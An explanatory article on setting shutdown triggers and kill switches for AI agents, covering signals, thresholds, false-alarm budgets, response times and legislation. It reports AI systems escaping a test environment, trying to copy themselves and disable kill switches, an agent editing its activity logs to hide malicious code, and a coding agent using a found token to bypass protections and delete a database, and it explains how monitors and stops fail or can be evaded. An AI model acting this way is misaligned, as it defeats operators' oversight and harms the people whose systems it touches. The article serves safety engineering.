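# Setting and Testing the Triggers That Shut Down AI Systems

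## What a shutdown trigger is and how it can fail

A shutdown trigger is a rule that halts an AI system when a measured quantity crosses a set value. Refineries and chemical plants have long run separate safety systems that halt a process under hazardous conditions, and *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, starts from that practice to explain what an emergency shutdown of an AI system would involve. Unlike the pressure at which a vessel bursts, the point at which an AI system's behaviour turns dangerous can't be calculated, so whoever sets the trigger has to estimate it, usually from records of the system's past behaviour.

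### One agent, from signal to safe state

Suppose a company uses an AI agent (a language model that can act through software tools) to maintain its customer records. Staff give it jobs in plain language, such as correcting an address or merging two accounts that belong to the same person. The agent reads the records it needs, writes its changes to the database and reports back. Each job is one run, and most runs change fewer than ten records.

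The company worries that the agent will misread a job and overwrite thousands of records, and that it will obey an instruction a stranger has planted in a customer's message. So the company routes every request through a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and the database and counts the records changed in the current run. That count is the *signal*, the quantity the trigger monitors. A gateway can supply other signals too. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends looking for sudden spikes in call rates, unusually large data pulls and repeated permission denials.

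The company sets the trigger to fire at 50 records. This value is the *threshold*, which engineers call a setpoint. When the count reaches 50, the gateway carries out the *stop* by canceling the agent's database credential.

The database may still be unsafe after the gateway cancels the agent's credential. The fiftieth change may have been half of a merge, with the old account deleted and the new one not yet written. A dozen more edits may be waiting in a queue that another program will carry out under its own credential. The *safe state* is the condition in which the halted system can do no further harm. In this example, the system reaches it when the gateway refuses the agent's requests, the queue is empty and someone has repaired the half-finished merge. The *response time* runs from the start of the dangerous event until the system reaches the safe state, so it is longer than the time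 the gateway needs to cancel a credential.

### Kill switches and circuit breakers

The company might also put a button on a supervisor's screen that cancels the same credential. That button is a *kill switch*, a means of halting a system quickly, usually operated by a person. A trigger that acts automatically, and that may allow a restart once the cause has cleared, is a *circuit breaker*. The terms are used loosely, and Feldgoise and colleagues count both as kill switches. The Alan Turing Institute's *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers* describes an automatic breaker with much the same parts as the example. Software tracks a system continuously, and when a measurement passes its threshold, the breaker slows requests, reduces the service, shuts the system down or hands over to a backup. In 2024, Andy Zou and colleagues used the name "circuit breakers" for something different, a training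 method that alters a model's internal representations to interrupt harmful output.

A supervisor with a shutdown button can consider things the gateway cannot measure, such as whether today's job really requires hundreds of changes. But she has to be watching and willing to press it. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall reports two doubts about relying on people. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, points out that people would have to decide when a shutdown is warranted, possibly before they have all the information. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation thinks a local cutoff is probably trivial to build, but that the incentives are against using it because stopping a system has competitive and operational costs. An automatic trigger moves the decision earlier, to when someone chooses the threshold. That person has time to think but can't know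 the details of the run that will eventually cross it.

The automatic restart needs some care when the system is an AI agent. Ordinary software breakers often have one. For example, aiobreaker, a Python library listed by the Alan Turing Institute, has settings for a failure threshold and a reset timeout, which is how long the breaker waits before letting requests through again. This works well if a database outage caused the failed requests, because the failures stop when the outage ends. But if the agent was obeying an instruction planted in a message, the instruction will still be there after the timeout, and the agent may obey it again.

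### Four failures

On the day the post office renumbers a district, staff ask the agent to update 400 addresses. The agent is updating them correctly when the gateway halts it at the fiftieth. This is a *false alarm*, a stop when nothing dangerous was happening (engineers call it a spurious trip). Here somebody loses half an hour, but the consequences can be much worse in a service where time matters. The Alan Turing Institute warns that such interruptions may do more harm than the faults they were meant to prevent.

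A *miss* is a dangerous run that the trigger does not stop, or stops too late. For example, the agent might replace the bank details in 40 records with those of a fraudster, and the count would never reach 50. Adjusting the threshold doesn't really solve this, because the danger lies in what the agent wrote, and the signal measures only how many records it changed. The agent might also damage 45 records in each of a hundred runs. Because the gateway restarts its count with each run, 4,500 records would be damaged without an alarm. The Alan Turing Institute describes this pattern, noting that a skilled attack or a slow decline in performance can stay below every threshold while the damage adds up.

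A late stop needs a different remedy from other trigger failures, because only a faster response makes much difference. Suppose the agent changes 20 records a second, the gateway refreshes its count every ten seconds, and cancelling the credential takes another five. If the count passes 50 just after a refresh, the trigger fires ten seconds later and the edits stop five seconds after that. In those 15 seconds the agent changes 300 more records, for a total of about 350. Suppose also that the company can restore 200 records from backup in a working day and regards anything beyond that as serious harm. The *margin*, the distance between the threshold and the point where harm begins, is then 150 records, and the agent changes twice that many during the delay. Even with the threshold lowered to a single record, the agent could still change about 300, and the trigger would interrupt every job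 that changed anything.

A person or a program can also order a stop that does not work. For example, the gateway may cancel the agent's credential after the agent has found a second one that an earlier job left in a file. The gateway may also have crashed under the flood of requests; the Alan Turing Institute observes that monitoring software is one more thing that can break. Engineers call the chance that a stop will fail when ordered the *probability of failure on demand*. It is hard to judge from ordinary operation, because a trigger that has never fired, even in a false alarm, provides no evidence that the stop works.

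With more capable systems, the agent itself may cause the trigger to fail. According to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, AI models have already tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable the switch. A partial solution is to require a working signal to keep the system running, rather than to stop it. Sherlock favours credentials that expire after a set time. Nitzberg suggests building a check into each data-centre chip that stops the chip unless a message arrives every minute. Under either arrangement, a broken connection stops even a healthy system, so there will be some extra false alarms.

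### What moving the threshold does

Counting records is a crude method, so let the company try a better signal. A second model reads the log of each run as it grows and gives it a risk score from 0 to 100. To choose a threshold, the company takes ten past runs, which staff have sorted into safe and unsafe, and notes the highest score in each. The numbers are invented:

- safe runs: 5, 12, 20, 34, 58
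- unsafe runs: 41, 55, 67, 80, 93

The trigger fires when the score reaches the threshold.

| Threshold | False alarms (of 5 safe runs) | Misses (of 5 unsafe runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 30 | 2 | 0 |
| 40 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 | 0 | 2 |
| 70 | 0 | 3 |
| 90 | 0 | 4 |

No threshold eliminates both false alarms and misses, because one safe run scored 58, higher than two of the unsafe runs. Raising the threshold never increases false alarms and never reduces misses. A threshold of 50 is worse than 40 because it stops as many safe runs and misses one more unsafe run, and 70 is worse than 60 in the same way. That leaves 40 and 60 as the reasonable candidates in the table. At 40 the company interrupts one safe run in five, while at 60 it interrupts none but lets two unsafe runs in five go ahead. The choice between them depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, not only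 on the scores. Reducing both kinds at once requires a signal that better separates safe runs from unsafe ones.

Ten runs are also far too few to rely on. At a threshold of 40 the trigger caught all five unsafe runs, but a trigger that misses 45% of unsafe runs in the long term would still catch five out of five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The company also picked its threshold after looking at these scores, which makes the result look better than it is.

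Misses are also harder to notice than false alarms. A miss may stay hidden for months, but a false alarm stops the work at once and somebody complains. An operator who adjusts a threshold in response to complaints will therefore tend to move it towards fewer stops.

### Two meanings of "conservative"

People use "conservative" in two opposite senses when they describe thresholds. To a safety engineer, a conservative threshold stops the system early, even though some of those stops will be needless. In the table, that would be 30 or 40. The Alan Turing Institute instead says that "conservative thresholds" may miss genuine failures, and contrasts them with "overly sensitive settings", which produce too many false alarms. In that sense, the conservative setting is 60 or 70.

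"Conservative" means cautious, and people can be cautious about stopping a safe run or about letting a dangerous one continue. Statisticians commonly worry about false alarms, so they call a method conservative if it produces fewer of them than its stated limit. A shutdown trigger that is conservative in this sense interrupts fewer safe runs but lets more dangerous ones continue. Two colleagues who agree to "be conservative" could therefore adjust the trigger in opposite directions. The engineer's sense is more useful for shutdown triggers, and in that sense a *non-conservative* error is one towards letting the system run on.

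Calling a threshold "high" or "low" is also ambiguous, because raising a threshold can cause more or fewer stops depending on what it measures. The Alan Turing Institute gives the example of a medical system that stops recommending diagnoses if the model's confidence falls below 85% or its error rate rises above 2%. Raising the confidence threshold to 90% produces more stops, while raising the error threshold to 3% produces fewer.

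### Bills that require a switch and set no threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI startup Hugging Face. Two days later, as IT Brew recounts, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress. The bill would require the largest providers to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such a step after a "covered incident". The bill also addresses the possibility that a stop fails, since the company would have to confirm that it had complied and the Secretary would have to verify this by audit, inspection or similar means.

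They gave much less attention to what should trigger a shutdown. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, by which time any shutdown would be late. They also include things that might happen earlier, such as a system concealing its actions from a monitor. But the bill doesn't specify a signal to measure, a threshold or an acceptable rate of false alarms. It does require response measures to be "calibrated" to the severity and immediacy of the risk. The Secretary would also have to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days, which could fill some of the gap.

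The other 2026 proposals seem no more specific on this point, at least as journalists have described them. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which failed to get fast-track approval in September, would let the companies decide whether to use the switch, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). In November the California governor's administration proposed letting state officials halt a model on "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. That standard requires human judgement and includes no number that an engineer could program. Frazier (2026) complains more broadly in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would use these switches, what they would shut off and when their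 use would be justified.

Legislators have a decent reason to leave the numbers out. A good signal for an agent that edits customer records may be worthless for one that writes software, and a threshold that suits this year's model may not suit the next. But someone still has to choose the signal and threshold, and for an automatic trigger that will normally be the operator. The operator bears the disruption from every false alarm directly, but shares the harm with everyone else when the trigger fails to fire.

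## Choosing the signal, the stop and the response time

It is safer to choose a trigger by starting from the harm. The operator names the event to prevent, then the last moment at which anyone could still prevent it, then the earliest sign that it is coming. The trigger has to work in the time between that sign and that last moment. Operators often start instead with whatever their systems already measure, and may end up with a trigger that guards against the wrong thing.

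### Working backwards from the harm

The best-documented example comes from ordinary software at the American stockbroker Knight Capital. In late July 2012, a technician installing new code missed one of the eight servers that ran Knight's order router. On 1 August, that server ran an old function that no longer tracked how much of each customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending orders. According to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight ultimately lost over $460 million on positions it had never meant to take.

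Knight needed to prevent a flood of orders that no customer had asked for. It could have stopped each order only before it left the router, because once a trade went through, Knight owned the shares or owed them. The earliest sign came at about 8:01 that morning, when an internal system began emailing staff about an error involving the old function. It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody had designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

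Knight had controls, but they were in the wrong places. One limited how far an order's price could differ from the market price, which could not stop too many orders at ordinary prices. Another set a $2 million limit on the account where the stray trades accumulated, but Knight had never connected that limit to anything that could block an order. When the firm assessed its safeguards in 2011, staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

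For the company whose AI agent edits customer records, the exercise gives a different answer for each harm, so one trigger is unlikely to suit both. If the agent overwrites thousands of records, the last moment comes within seconds. If it puts a fraudster's bank details in 40 records, the harm happens when the company next makes a payment, perhaps days later. That leaves time for a slow check, such as phoning the customers whose details have changed.

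### Counts, scores and heartbeats

A count of actions, money spent or repeated calls is the easiest signal to build. How early the count rises depends on where the counting happens. A gateway that counts requests before passing them on can hold back the request that crosses the threshold, whereas a program that counts from a log always lags behind the system's actions. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool worked from completed trades and fell behind when trading was heavy, so its reports that morning were inaccurate.

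Ratios are often better than plain counts. The SEC suggests that Knight could have compared the number of orders leaving its router with the number entering it. A busy day raises both numbers, but Knight's malfunction turned 212 incoming orders into millions of outgoing ones. For the records agent, the gateway could compare the number of changes with the number of records named in the job. The 400 address updates that caused a false alarm at a threshold of 50 would then look normal.

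Persuasion can't change a count, but slow or small-scale damage can stay below the threshold, so counts work best on runaway activity. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from the U.S., Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a group of agents that keep replanning and handing each other vague subtasks. The agents begin passing on false results only after tool calls and messages have multiplied enough to strain the system, so a count of repeated calls would rise first.

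A risk score from a second model can give an even earlier warning, because the model can read what the agent is about to do. The agencies recommend having a secondary agent check new tasks against policy before they run. But the agent or an attacker may have written the text that the second model reads, and a planted instruction that fools one model may fool the other. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a purchasing agent through a compromised tool and approves payments under the agent's trusted identity. The audit log looks legitimate, so a model scoring it would probably rate the risk as low.

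Agents can also tamper with the record. During a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, an agent built on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged the code. Altered records can make a score wrong, which is a reason to follow the agencies' advice and give agents no write access to logs.

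Scores can fail without anyone noticing. If the scoring model times out, the last score may stay in place. An update to the scoring model can also shift all its scores, so that a score of 60 no longer means what it did when the company chose its threshold.

A *heartbeat* is a regular message showing that a program is still running, and the signal is its absence. A missing heartbeat can reveal that the monitor has crashed or lost its connection. Suppose the monitor sends the gateway a message every five seconds, and the gateway halts the agent when three in a row fail to arrive. If the monitor crashes just after sending a message, the halt comes 15 seconds later. Heartbeats don't detect misbehaviour, because an agent can keep sending them while it overwrites thousands of records.

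Halting after one missing message would cut this to five seconds but cause more false alarms. If the network loses 1% of messages at random, about 173 of the day's 17,280 messages will be lost, and each loss will cause a false alarm. Three losses in a row would happen about once every two months (17,280 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.017 a day). Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so three in a row would happen more often than this.

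The heartbeat also has to come from the part of the monitor that does the checking. If a separate loop sends it, the messages can keep arriving after the checking has frozen. In a more demanding version, the monitor scores a run the company knows to be dangerous and includes the result in each message.

### Stops, from one tool to a whole data centre

Kill switches can operate at many levels, from the hardware to the software and networks through which an AI system acts. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that each level has an owner with the technical control to use the switch, who may not be the company that built the system. The stops below are ordered roughly from narrow to broad.

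| Stop | What it ends | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Block one tool | One kind of action | The agent, by another route |
| Revoke credentials | Access to systems that check them | Requests already approved; access through other credentials |
| End the run | The agent's own process | Sub-agents, queued jobs and scripts it has started |
| Cut the network | Contact with outside systems, or with the model | Programs on the same machine |
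| Power down hardware | Everything on those machines | Copies and files elsewhere |

Blocking a tool is the least disruptive stop, and it may be enough when an agent is only overeager. The security company Check Point argues for this in ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* (in English, "an AI agent's kill switch is only the last resort"). It wants an immediate, automatic halt for agents that an attacker has hijacked. For agents that pursue a legitimate task too stubbornly, which it considers much more common, it prefers to block the dangerous action and offer a safe alternative. In Check Point's experiments, offering an alternative stopped attacks about as well as plain blocking, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did with no safeguard. These were a security company's own laboratory tests, so the results need independent confirmation. It can also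 be hard to tell which kind of agent is involved, because a hijacked agent and a stubborn one may delete exactly the same files.

A block does not help if the agent can reach the same system by another route. PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database when a coding agent found a long-lived access token on disk and used it on an old interface belonging to the cloud provider, Railway. Abdelwahab admits on Railway's blog that Railway had already built protections against this, but that the agent bypassed them by going directly to the old interface.

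Revoking credentials works only if the operator knows about every credential and the receiving system checks it every time it is used. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about software that checks an agent's permissions once, at startup, and then relies on the remembered answer. An attacker can exploit that outdated approval. Revoking a permission would also have no effect until the software checks again.

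Ending the run means halting the software that connects the model to files and tools. Telling the model to stop is much weaker. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that even a convincing instruction is worth little if the agent can keep using its tools. Some agents also create sub-agents, which may keep running after the run that started them ends. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The company claims that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but only a test against an agent that really tries could establish this.

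The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026 that operators should always be able to "pull the plug". Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC expects operators to be able to do more than stop the AI process. It also wants controls that quickly restrict network access and break the connection between the agent and the model behind it.

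Cutting off the model stops the agent from choosing new actions, but a script it has already started can run to the end. That script can't reach anything outside if the network is cut, though an agent whose model runs on the same machine can keep working there. The NCSC's most restrictive network level combines a local model with no external access, so cutting the external network would stop nothing there. Keeping the agent and the model on separate infrastructure makes the network cut easier, and the NCSC advises that separation where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The operator also needs a separate route in, or the cut will lock out the staff who have to repair the damage.

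Hardware stops have the widest effects. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists kill switches on chips among the possible data-centre controls, along with limits on the connections between chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a think tank, proposed a scheme, much like the chip check that Nitzberg suggests, in which the manufacturer or a regulator has to keep renewing each chip's licence key. The renewal period determines how quickly the stop works. If the key lasts a month, a chip could run for almost a month after the regulator decides to stop renewing the key.

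Even powering down a whole data centre does not remove what the agent has put elsewhere. One of the agents in AISI's exercise left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what was left, because GitHub controlled that part of the stop.

The ladder is only approximate, since every level has both precise and blunt options. A network stop can block a single address, and a hardware stop can disconnect a single chip. Feldgoise and colleagues, who make this point, suggest looking for the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident, and asking who owns it, how to reach them and how to verify that it worked. This is good advice when there is time to try a narrow stop, check whether it worked and move on to the next. If serious harm is seconds away, it is better to begin with a broad stop and restore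 service piece by piece.

### When the monitor fails or work is half done

When a gateway stops receiving risk scores, it must either refuse the next request (*failing closed*) or let it through (*failing open*). The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop by default and refer uncertain cases to a person. They also recommend keeping part of the service running when some functions fail, which can conflict with stopping by default.

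The right default depends on what happens while the system is off. Customer records don't deteriorate if nobody edits them for an hour, so the company's gateway should fail closed. But if an agent controls the cooling of a building full of computers, the computers keep producing heat after the agent stops. The trigger therefore has to cut off the agent and hand control to something else, such as a simple thermostat or a person. A partial stop is sometimes possible. The gateway could let the records agent read but not write, although if the company is worried about stolen data, it should block reading.

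An attacker who can crash the monitor can exploit either choice. If the gateway fails open, they get unchecked access to the database, and if it fails closed, they can shut down the service whenever they like. For most systems that handle valuable data or money, the shutdown is easier to tolerate because it is at least visible.

Missing data can also look like a safe reading. If a counter crashes and the gateway reads the blank as zero, the trigger will never fire. Old data are just as misleading. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks kept generating automatic price quotes from weekend test data, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight had no mechanism to test whether its systems relied on stale data. Timestamping every reading, and treating any that is too old as missing, would catch both faults.

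Stopping by default causes problems when it interrupts work. Check Point's examples are a software migration and a customer's request left unfinished. For the records agent's merge, the company can set the database to treat the deletion and the new entry as one transaction, so that it carries out both or neither. Cancelling the credential halfway through then leaves the old account intact. This doesn't work for a job that spans several systems. For those jobs, the company can record how to reverse each step before the agent takes it, and have a separate program, with its own credential, undo the completed steps in reverse order.

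No program can take back an email once it is sent, and recovering a payment may depend on whoever received it. The company can hold outgoing emails and payments in a queue for a few minutes so that they can still be stopped, as long as the stop also freezes the queue. Letting the agent finish its current task before halting is tidier, but unwise if an attacker may have chosen the task.

Harm can keep growing after a clean stop. When Knight's orders ceased, it held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares short, so it owed shares it didn't own. Any price movement could still add to the loss. Knight's safe state therefore required both an end to new orders and a way to close the positions it already had.

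### The response-time budget

The response time has three parts, and together they must fit into the time available:

detection + decision + execution < time to irreversible harm

Detection lasts from the start of the dangerous event until the alarm. Decision lasts from the alarm until a person or program orders the stop, and execution lasts from that order until the system is in its safe state. Any of the three can use up all the time allowed for the response.

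In AISI's exercise, detection took the most time. The unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, general network monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff were reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. An instant kill switch would have saved at most that hour, out of about three days. Luckily, a human maintainer had refused the malicious code. AISI now plans to monitor each evaluation as it runs.

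Knight lost time deciding how to respond. Senior staff noticed large positions building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits. They couldn't quickly tell where the positions were coming from, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. So the technology team tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began running the old function as well.

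The SEC doesn't give losses minute by minute, so estimating what a faster stop would have saved requires an assumption. The simplest is that positions and losses grew at an even rate, which makes the loss about $10.2 million a minute. This probably exaggerates the early losses, because the failed repair added more faulty servers partway through, and a larger position usually costs more per share to sell off, since selling it pushes the price down further. The last column is therefore calculated as if the loss grew with the square of the time.

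| Orders stop after | Unwanted positions, even rate | Loss, even rate | Loss, square of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $0.15 billion | $10 million | $0.2 million |
| 20 minutes | $3.0 billion | $204 million | $91 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million | $460 million |

On either assumption, the extra 19 minutes cost between $90 million and $195 million. Neither column is a reconstruction of what happened, but the difference is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were well off.

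The same figures can be used to estimate how quickly Knight needed to respond. Suppose the firm had decided that it could tolerate a loss of $7.5 million, about what the stale test data had cost it the year before. At the even rate, it would have reached that loss in 44 seconds. People looking at a delayed screen can't reliably diagnose a fault and agree on a shutdown in that time, so the decision had to be automatic. Knight's $2 million limit would have been enough if it had been connected to the router, since the positions would have passed it in about a second. A limit ten times higher would have taken eight seconds to reach and still left 36 to block the orders, so the exact threshold mattered far less than the missing connection. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

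Sometimes no stop is fast enough. The founder of PocketOS says the agent deleted the database and its backups in a single request. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. An alarm after the request would have been useless. One remedy is to require a person's approval before such a request goes through, as the six cyber agencies recommend for deleting critical records. Another is to keep the harm reversible for longer. Railway recovered the data and has since changed its interface so that every deletion can be reversed for 48 hours, as Abdelwahab explains. This gives a person two days to notice, provided that the agent can't cancel the delay.

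Slowing a system down also gives more time to stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require throttling as one of its graduated measures, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. If the gateway limits the records agent to two changes a second instead of 20, the agent can make only 30 more changes during the 15-second delay rather than 300, well within the company's margin of 150. Most jobs change fewer than ten records and would take at most five seconds longer. The 400 address updates would take a little over three minutes.

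## How many false alarms a stop can afford

Dangerous runs are usually rare, so even an accurate trigger will stop far more safe runs than dangerous ones. Suppose the company's records agent now does 10,000 runs a day, and on average one of them is dangerous. The trigger catches 90% of dangerous runs and stops 1% of safe ones. On an average day, it will halt about 100 safe runs (1% of 9,999) and 0.9 dangerous ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

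*Precision*, the share of alarms that are real, depends on both the trigger and the *base rate*, the proportion of runs that are dangerous. If one run in ten were dangerous, ten out of eleven alarms from the same trigger would be real. Precision measured on a test set full of dangerous runs is therefore a poor guide to precision in daily use.

If one run in 10,000 were dangerous, the trigger could stop only about 0.009% of safe runs, or less than one a day, for half its alarms to be real. The company would need about 33,000 recorded safe runs with no false alarms to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was that low. These figures also assume that the trigger makes one decision per run. A trigger that checks each run many times has more chances to raise a false alarm.

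### When a stop is worth its cost

Whether 100 false alarms a day are too many depends on how much harm each one does and how much harm the real alarms prevent. An operator can compare the two to set a *false-alarm budget*, the largest share of safe runs it is willing to stop. Finding a threshold that stays within that budget is a separate statistical problem.

Let q be the probability that a run is dangerous, given the signal at that moment. Let H be the harm a stop would prevent if the run is dangerous, and C the cost of stopping, which the company pays either way. On average a stop prevents qH of harm, so it is worthwhile when

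qH > C, or equivalently q > C/H.

Suppose a stop costs $20 of staff time and a dangerous run does $50,000 of damage that a stop would prevent. C/H is 0.0004, so the company should stop any run with more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of being dangerous, even though that run is very probably safe. The trigger's stops cost about $2,000 a day and prevent $45,000 of damage a day. The table shows how the answer changes with the harm when the $20 cost, the 90% catch rate and the rate of one dangerous run in 10,000 stay the same.

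| Harm prevented per dangerous run | Stop when the chance of danger exceeds | Safe runs the company could afford to stop |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 2% | 0.44% |
| $50,000 | 0.04% | 22% |
| $1 million | 0.002% | All of them |

If the harm would be $1 million, the expected harm from an average run is $100, five times the cost of stopping it. The company should then have someone check every run before the run changes anything, or find another safeguard.

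A trigger can be worth having and still have the wrong threshold. Suppose that lowering the threshold would catch 95% of dangerous runs instead of 90%, but stop 5% of safe runs instead of 1%. If each dangerous run does $50,000 of harm, the trigger would still prevent much more harm than it cost. But the change would add about 400 false alarms a day, costing $8,000, to prevent an extra $2,500 of harm. Deciding whether to lower a threshold therefore requires comparing the costs and benefits of stopping the additional runs.

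Much of the difficulty is in estimating q and H. A risk score of 60 shouldn't be treated as a 60% chance of danger unless someone has checked such scores against actual outcomes. H should include only the harm that a stop can still prevent, which shrinks as the alarm gets later. It should also include harm to people other than the operator. If the operator counts only the $5,000 of damage it would bear itself, its threshold for q will be ten times too high, and it will stop the system too rarely.

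Preventing severe harm can justify many needless shutdowns. If a full shutdown cost $1 million in lost business, it would break even at a 1% chance of preventing $100 million of damage, or 99 needless shutdowns for each necessary one. But nobody can tell from records containing no damage on that scale whether the chance is 1% or 0.01%, so the calculation depends on judgement.

### Robots restarted from saved states

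After a real stop, nobody can see what would have happened if the system had carried on. In a simulator, researchers can return to the same moment and try both stopping and continuing. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) did this with two robot policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policies attempted tasks 1,562 times and failed 262 times. The researchers saved the complete state of the robot and policy every eight or ten steps, then restarted from those states repeatedly, producing 128,340 branches.

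In each branch the robot either continued as before or first ran a scripted recovery. The script made it freeze, sometimes lower its arm and open the gripper, and then pull back before trying again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues called a state recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success from there was at least 50%. In the main test of OpenVLA-OFT, just 14 of 66 failures passed through a recoverable state when the robot could only continue. When the scripted recovery was also available, 34 did. The other 32 had no recoverable state at any point where the researchers tried a restart.

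When recovery was possible, it was usually possible only early in the run. The median last recoverable state was at step 44 of 220 for continuing, and at step 64 when the recovery script was also available. A simple monitor meant to fire when the robot's arm stopped making progress did not fire until step 133 on average. Using the script could also make recovery less likely. On one deliberately weakened version of the policy, 50 of 51 failures were recoverable by continuing but only 43 by using the script.

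The researchers also calculated how often a monitor could stop the robot wrongly before it would be cheaper to have no monitor at all. Their stop abandons the attempt and starts a fresh one. It costs one *reset*, and they measure every other cost in resets too. The break-even false-alarm rate is

p/(1 − p) × d × c × (T_f − t_d) ÷ (1 + c × (t_fa − T_s) + C_never)

The values below are for OpenVLA-OFT with the progress monitor.

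| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of attempts that fail | 0.137 |
| d | Share of failures the monitor catches | 0.879 |
| c | Cost of one step, in resets | 0.00103 |
| T_f | Length of a failed attempt, in steps | 220 |
| t_d | Average step of an alarm on a failure | 133 |
| t_fa | Average step of a false alarm | 61.9 |
| T_s | Steps the wrongly stopped attempts would have taken | 116 |
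| C_never | Cost of completing a task with no monitor | 0.297 |

The first factor, p/(1 − p), is the number of failures for each success, here about 0.16. The part before the division sign is the work saved by catching a failure. A failed attempt needs a reset whether the monitor stops it or the robot runs out of time, so a stop saves only the remaining 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets. The part after the division sign is the work added by a false alarm. The robot needs a reset it would otherwise have avoided (1) and has to repeat the task from the beginning (0.30), but it skips the steps it would have taken to finish (about 0.06). The total is 1.24 resets, nearly 14 times the saving from catching a failure.

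These values give a break-even false-alarm rate of 1.01%. The researchers had tuned the monitor to a 5% rate, but its rate on new attempts was 7.25%. Using it therefore took 0.08 more resets per completed task than leaving the robot alone. For π0.5, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

Even a detector that identified every failure at the first step could stop only 2.78% to 3.32% of successful attempts with OpenVLA-OFT, and 2.02% to 2.39% with π0.5, before its false alarms outweighed its savings. The exact limit depends on when the false alarms occur and how long the interrupted attempts would have lasted. Stopping a failure immediately saves only 220 steps, which is worth less than a quarter of a reset.

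Across 15 comparisons, none of the monitors was clearly better than never intervening, yet standard tests of detection and timing came out in their favour in 61 of 75 verdicts. Part of the reason for the monitors' good results is that every failure in the experiment ran to the 220-step time limit, so a score that only counted steps could separate failures from successes perfectly once the attempts were over.

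Monitors did better when failures were common or when responding to an alarm cost less. On a weakened policy that failed 34% of the time, one monitor reduced costs. Responding to alarms with the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the monitors' excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but they still showed no benefit in the main tests.

The only losses in this experiment are resets. The failed robots ran out of time in a simulator, without breaking anything or hurting anyone. If each failure also caused damage as bad as one reset, and the alarm came early enough to prevent it, the break-even rate for the progress monitor would rise from 1% to about 11%, above its actual false-alarm rate. The 2% to 3.3% range is therefore no guide to how many false alarms are acceptable from a trigger that guards against serious harm, though the method of calculating it is useful.

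### Alerting a person and stopping a run

An alert is usually less disruptive than a stop because the run continues while someone checks it, so a false alarm takes up a few minutes of attention. Since the lowest probability worth acting on is C/H, a response with a smaller C can have a lower threshold.

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) give an example using SWE-agent, which tries to fix software faults. They build a compact map of the agent's behaviour from its logs and measure how much each run loops. The trigger fires when this cycle rate passes the threshold. The last column is estimated from the other figures and the share of test runs that failed (84.3%).

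| Threshold | Alarms that were real | Failing runs caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 86.4% | 85.2% | About 72% |
| 0.842 | 90.5% | 65.3% | About 37% |
| 0.917 | 95.6% | 38.9% | About 10% |
| 0.957 | 100% | 11.3% | 0% |

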